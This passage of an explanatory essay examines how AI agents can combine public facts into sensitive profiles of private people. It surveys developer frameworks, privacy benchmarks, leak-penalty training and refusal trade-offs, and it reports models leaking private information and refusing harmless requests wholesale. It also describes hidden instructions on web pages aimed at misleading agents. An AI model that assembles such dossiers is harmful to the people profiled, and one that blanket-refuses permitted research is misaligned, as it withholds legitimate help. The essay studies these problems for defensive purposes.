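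This is partly because the framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A fraudster who took £300 from each victim would need hundreds of millions of victims to do that much damage. A government with a file on every citizen might do great harm without reaching either figure, because the definition does not count lost freedom.

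The first version of OpenAI's framework, from 2023, also tracked persuasion. When OpenAI removed that category in April 2025, the company said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for models, its limits on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework now covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, makes harmful manipulation one of four risks that every company signing its safety chapter must assess. The code mentions "personalised targeting", but only of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. That could cover profiles like the ones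 GoLaxy made of members of Congress, but it would not cover a fake letter to Carol. Companies must also consider risks to fundamental rights, including privacy, but profiling is not one of the four risks they must always assess.

OpenAI has signed the code, so it has to assess manipulation for European regulators even though its own main framework no longer tracks it. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the code and a Californian law.

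Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has focused on weapons and on AI that could automate AI research. Anthropic left persuasion out of a 2024 version because, it said, it did not yet understand the ability well enough. The International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts write for governments, had a section on privacy in its first edition in January 2025. The 2026 edition covers manipulation and criminal uses of AI but has no separate section on privacy.

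### Conduct that the rules forbid

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. It contains rules that users can't override and defaults that they can, as *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) includes privacy among the rules that users can't override. Models must refuse requests for another person's private or sensitive details, even when those details are already online.

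In that version's examples, a model may give out a mayor's office number but not her personal one. If someone asks for the home addresses and credit card numbers of a company's staff, the model should withhold them, even if they have already leaked, and suggest a better way to approach the company. But a model that refuses on privacy grounds to list estate agents in a Texas town also breaks the Spec.

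OpenAI has revised the Spec since then, most recently on 29 October 2026 (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the previous version and found that the most basic prohibitions, including one on mass surveillance, had not changed. The explanation of the fixed rules' purpose now puts more emphasis on preventing models from exposing private personal information.

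It is unclear how these rules apply to Carol. A model that checked each page against the 2025 rule would have no reason to stop, because her race result, her review and the library's rota are neither private nor sensitive. If the model checked its own conclusions instead, it would withhold her diagnosis, which is plainly sensitive. The rule allows this second reading, because it says that whether information is private depends partly on context. But in all of its examples the user asks for an item by name, and in none does the model work out something sensitive that nobody requested. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the examples added in the new version have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

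The new version also has a section on information that a model knows from earlier conversations, files or tools. According to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026), it asks for "contextual integrity", Nissenbaum's term. In the section's example, a user who once told the model that she is pregnant wants to write to her colleagues. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes the message as one that should tell them she would like a different restaurant but must not reveal the pregnancy. The section also tells models to distinguish what a user said from what the model inferred. These rules would help the cancer survivor whose chatbot hinted at the illness on an insurance form, but they do less for Carol, who has told the stranger's agent nothing.

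A written rule does not guarantee that a model will follow it. As Cornelißen notes, OpenAI acknowledges in the Spec that its released models do not yet fully follow it. When OpenAI tested its models against an earlier version of the Spec, the later GPT-5 models complied in roughly 85% to 89% of cases. These figures are averages across every kind of rule, so compliance with the privacy rules may be higher or lower.

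Anthropic's usage policy, as updated in September 2025, forbids customers from tracking someone's location, emotional state or communications without consent. The company's constitution for its model Claude, which describes how Claude should think and behave, lists privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among the values Claude should weigh, alongside people's right to get information. Weighing these values leaves more to the model's judgement than a ban would.

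The 2025 Model Spec's rules on manipulation mainly protected people's political views. Under these rules, a model should not write a letter that exploits a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. It should not even tailor political arguments to a user who describes himself and asks it to change his mind, because he might be describing someone else. Other rules covered fraud. But a seizure-alarm advertisement timed for Carol's ride home is not political, so the rule on political manipulation does not cover it, and it is probably legal.

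| Document | Compiling facts about a person | Surveillance | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Not tracked | Not tracked | Not tracked since 2025 |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Forbids revealing private information | Forbids mass surveillance | Forbids political targeting (2025 version) |
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Anthropic's usage policy | Forbids violating people's privacy | Forbids tracking without consent | Forbids influence operations |
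| Google DeepMind's framework | Not covered | Not covered | Must be measured |
| EU code of practice | Only as a risk to rights in general | Only as a risk to rights in general | Must be measured |

### Tests of whether a model respects a setting

In 2023 Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues published ConfAIde, a set of increasingly difficult tasks that test whether models keep information in the setting where it belongs. In the easiest tasks, the model rates how sensitive a kind of information is. In harder ones, it has to keep a character's secret, or write up a meeting for someone who should not learn everything said there. GPT-4 revealed private information in 39% of cases where people would not have, and ChatGPT in 57%.

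A year later Yijia Shao and colleagues published PrivacyLens, which tests what a model does as well as what it says it would do. The model has access to a user's messages and files, and has to write an email or a post. GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in 26% of cases and Llama-3-70B in 39%, even when instructed to protect privacy. Models often leaked information after correctly answering a separate question about whether sharing it would be wrong. Both models are now old, so these rates are a poor guide to current ones, but the gap between what models answered and what they did is a good reason to test agents while they carry out tasks.

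*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) describes several successors. AgentDAM (2025) checks whether an agent working on a website uses only the personal data its task requires. SPILLage (2026) examines what agents on live shopping sites reveal through their behaviour as well as their words. TOP-Bench (2026), the closest to Carol's case, checks whether an agent's final answer combines individually harmless results from several tools into a sensitive conclusion.

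Of these tests, only TOP-Bench covers combining facts. The others mostly put a known secret in the material and check whether the model reveals it. A model could get a perfect score on PrivacyLens and still write Carol's dossier, because no page it reads contains her diagnosis.

### Searches that reveal a private document

An agent can also expose the person it works for. Suppose Carol's assistant can read her email, and she asks it to plan a summer holiday. It searches for the rules on driving after a seizure, then trains from her town, then hire cars available from late June. From these searches, the search engine company could guess much of what is in her email without seeing it.

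MosaicLeaks measures this risk with business documents from fictional companies. Each of its 1,001 tasks is a chain of questions in which the answer to one is needed for the next. In most tasks, the agent has to switch between a company's internal files and the public web. Gurung and colleagues generated 2,784 chains, discarded 1,023 with a model's help and another 760 by hand, and inspected all the rest.

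In one example, an agent searches the web twice for the growth of a grocer's online traffic in 2020. It finds the answer, 15%, in an internal file. The next question depends on that figure, so the agent searches the web for something else that was 15%. An observer who sees all three searches can work out that the grocer's traffic grew by 15%, although no single search reveals this.

The observer in the test is another language model, which receives only the agent's web searches, in order. Its tasks are to infer what the agent is researching, answer questions about the internal files, and state facts from them unprompted. Gurung and colleagues count a leak if the observer gets at least one private fact fully or partly right.

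Six openly available models were tested, and all of them leaked private information. Telling a model not to reveal such information reduced leaks a great deal for Gemma4-31B-IT but hardly at all for StepFun-3.5-Flash. For the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the leak rate fell from 34.0% to 25.5%, apparently mainly because the model searched the web less often rather than because it worded its searches more carefully.

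The researchers then trained the small model in two different ways:

| Version of the small model | Tasks fully solved | Tasks with a leak | Web searches per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.7% | 34.0% | 3.8 |
| Rewarded for good research | 59.3% | 51.8% | 7.4 |
| Also penalised for leaks | 58.1% | 6.5% | 5.1 |

Training the model only to do better research made it leak more, because it ran more searches and the observer had more of them to draw inferences from. A developer who looked only at the share of tasks solved would have seen an improvement. Adding the penalty removed most of the leaks and lowered the success rate by about one percentage point. The model still searched the web more than it had before training, but the share of its searches that named the company fell from 43% to 17%.

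#### Penalising the search that completes the picture

To calculate the penalty, the researchers trained a classifier to estimate the probability P that a set of searches leaks something. Let w be the agent's latest batch of searches, and W the same batch together with its earlier searches for the current question and the one before. The penalty is the larger of these two amounts:

- Direct leakage: max(0, P(w) − 0.5)
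- Mosaic leakage: max(0, P(W) − max(P(W without w), 0.5))

Suppose the earlier searches score 0.3, the new batch scores 0.2 by itself, and together they score 0.9. The direct leakage is zero because 0.2 is below 0.5. The mosaic leakage is 0.9 − 0.5, so the agent receives a penalty of 0.4 even though the new batch looks harmless by itself. If the earlier searches had already scored 0.8, the penalty for the same batch would be only 0.9 − 0.8, or 0.1. The model therefore learns to recognize when its next search would leak information in combination with earlier ones.

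The true leak rates depend on the observer. When Gurung and colleagues used a stronger observer, Claude Opus 4.7, on 100 of the tasks, the untrained model leaked in 52% and the penalised model in 14%. The observer also had every search from a task, with no other user's searches mixed in, and a real observer might not. The researchers trained only small models, of up to seven billion parameters, so larger models may respond differently.

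A similar penalty might teach an agent to stop before it completes a dossier on someone like Carol. But the classifier works from a prepared list of the company's private facts, and nobody could give a developer such a list for Carol without revealing her epilepsy. The developer would have to use general categories instead, such as health, home address and daily routine, and would sometimes protect facts the person doesn't mind sharing.

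### Why a single request is hard to judge

Checking each of an agent's steps separately can miss what the steps reveal together. The sensitive conclusion may appear only after the agent has done the work.

The opening request is also hard to judge. A tenant checking a landlord, a journalist, an old friend and a stalker could all write, "Find out what you can about Martin Hale." A model can ask why the user wants to know, but a stalker can lie and claim to be Hale's tenant.

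Anthropic's constitution suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the response that would be best across all of them. Suppose 1,000 people each ask for a full profile of a private person, and 20 of them mean harm. A model that always refuses prevents 20 harmful profiles but also withholds 980 harmless ones. Refusal is the better policy if the average harmful profile does more than 49 times as much damage as the average harmless one does good.

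That could easily be true of a profile that lets an abuser find his victim's home, but it is much less likely to be true of a report on whether Mr Hale owns the flat he is letting and whether a court has fined him for unsafe wiring. The tenant needs those two facts, but not Mr Hale's diagnosis or his daughter's school. A model that can't identify the user can still limit its answer to what is necessary for the stated purpose, which gives honest users most of what they want. This works less well for journalists, who may not know in advance which facts matter, as when the journalist who found the minister's villa needed the name of the minister's cousin.

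### What developers can do

The simplest protection is for the model to refuse. Chen and colleagues asked commercial chatbots to profile their 30 academics. Refusals were most common without web search, where they protected people least because hardly anything the models said was true. In this mode, Qwen3 Coder refused 97% of requests and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 70%. With web search, none of the chatbots refused anyone. Among five "deep research" products, only Gemini's refused, and it refused every time.

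Gemini's result shows that a developer can make a product refuse such requests consistently. But all 30 people had agreed to the investigation, so the result also shows the drawback of refusing everyone. Such a product cannot help the tenant, the journalist or someone who wants to know what strangers can find out about them.

Chen and colleagues also tested a simpler protection, a standing instruction that told the model to refuse tasks that invade privacy. They tried it on four models at each of four stages of their agent's work. It blocked 7% of attempts at GPT-4o's reasoning stage and none in the other 15 combinations of model and stage. Even these figures may overstate its effect, because the researchers also counted garbled output as blocked. Each stage looks like an ordinary research task, so even a model that follows the instruction may not refuse.

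This, along with the uneven effect of prompts in MosaicLeaks, suggests that developers should not rely on instructions alone. Training worked much better in MosaicLeaks, but it protected the agent's own user. Neither study tested whether training can stop an agent from profiling someone else.

A developer could also limit what an agent does across a whole task. The agent would track what it has gathered about each private person, and would stop or leave something out if the next fact would link the person's home address to their daily routine. This fits the problem better than checking each step separately, but it would interrupt long investigations that have a good purpose, and someone would have to decide which ones may continue. A developer that exempted journalists would have to decide who counts as one.

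If the limit covered a user's tasks over several months, the developer would need to keep a record of everyone that user had looked up. That record could reveal whom a journalist was investigating or which violent relative someone was trying to avoid. A limit that applied only within one task would not require such a record, but it would protect people less.

### What publishers can do

To limit the facts available for AI to combine, Chen and colleagues recommend that publishers stop automatically linking a person's profiles on different sites, remove hidden data from files, and avoid printing full names where initials would do. The researchers did not test any of these measures.

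Removing hidden data from files is the easiest safeguard to justify. Of 49 images that an AI agent collected, seven still carried data about how the picture was made, sometimes including where. Of 49 PDF files, 15 named their author or the software that produced them. Few readers would miss this information, although photographers sometimes rely on it for credit.

Leaving out names has greater drawbacks. The race organiser could list Carol as "C. Yates", and the library could publish the opening hours of its local-history desk without saying who is on duty. The stranger would then find it harder to work out when she cycles home. But runners would find it harder to look up their friends, and a reader who wanted Carol's help in particular would have to telephone. These changes would also do little to protect her diagnosis, which the stranger could infer from the shop review and her brother's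 post.

Publishers may have little reason to bother, because a university that announces a prize wants people to read the winner's name. In a second test with 30 volunteers from various occupations, 75% learned that someone had published information about them without their consent. All of them said they had no control over it.

### What individuals can do

Carol could edit her review and ask her brother to change his post. Either change would take little effort and might be enough to hide the diagnosis. But she would first need to know that the two posts matter, and copies may survive. Chen and colleagues found cases in which AI search tools kept showing details about people, including phone numbers, after the original posts had gone. They reported the problem to the platforms concerned, and only one said it intended to act.

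Some researchers have suggested that people hide text on their own web pages to distract or mislead an AI agent. Chen and colleagues tested hidden instructions, false facts and both together against four models. The best result was 0.23%, and in most cases the defence had no effect. False facts could also mislead a harmless assistant, such as one reading the page to a blind visitor. Carol also could not add hidden text to her brother's post or the library's rota.

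An audit seems to have helped most. After the agent showed volunteers what it could find and where, some stopped posting on the most revealing sites and unlinked their accounts. The researchers also helped volunteers ask publishers to erase pages, and succeeded in getting the original pages and their copies removed. They do not report how many requests failed. People who work in public would also lose something by removing information about themselves. For example, an academic who takes down her publication list to make herself harder to profile would also find it harder to get hired.

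A model that always refuses to profile people could not run such an audit, so it could not warn Carol. A developer could let people search for information about themselves after proving their identity, but Carol would then have to show an AI company identification, such as her passport, to learn what a stranger might be able to find out without doing so.
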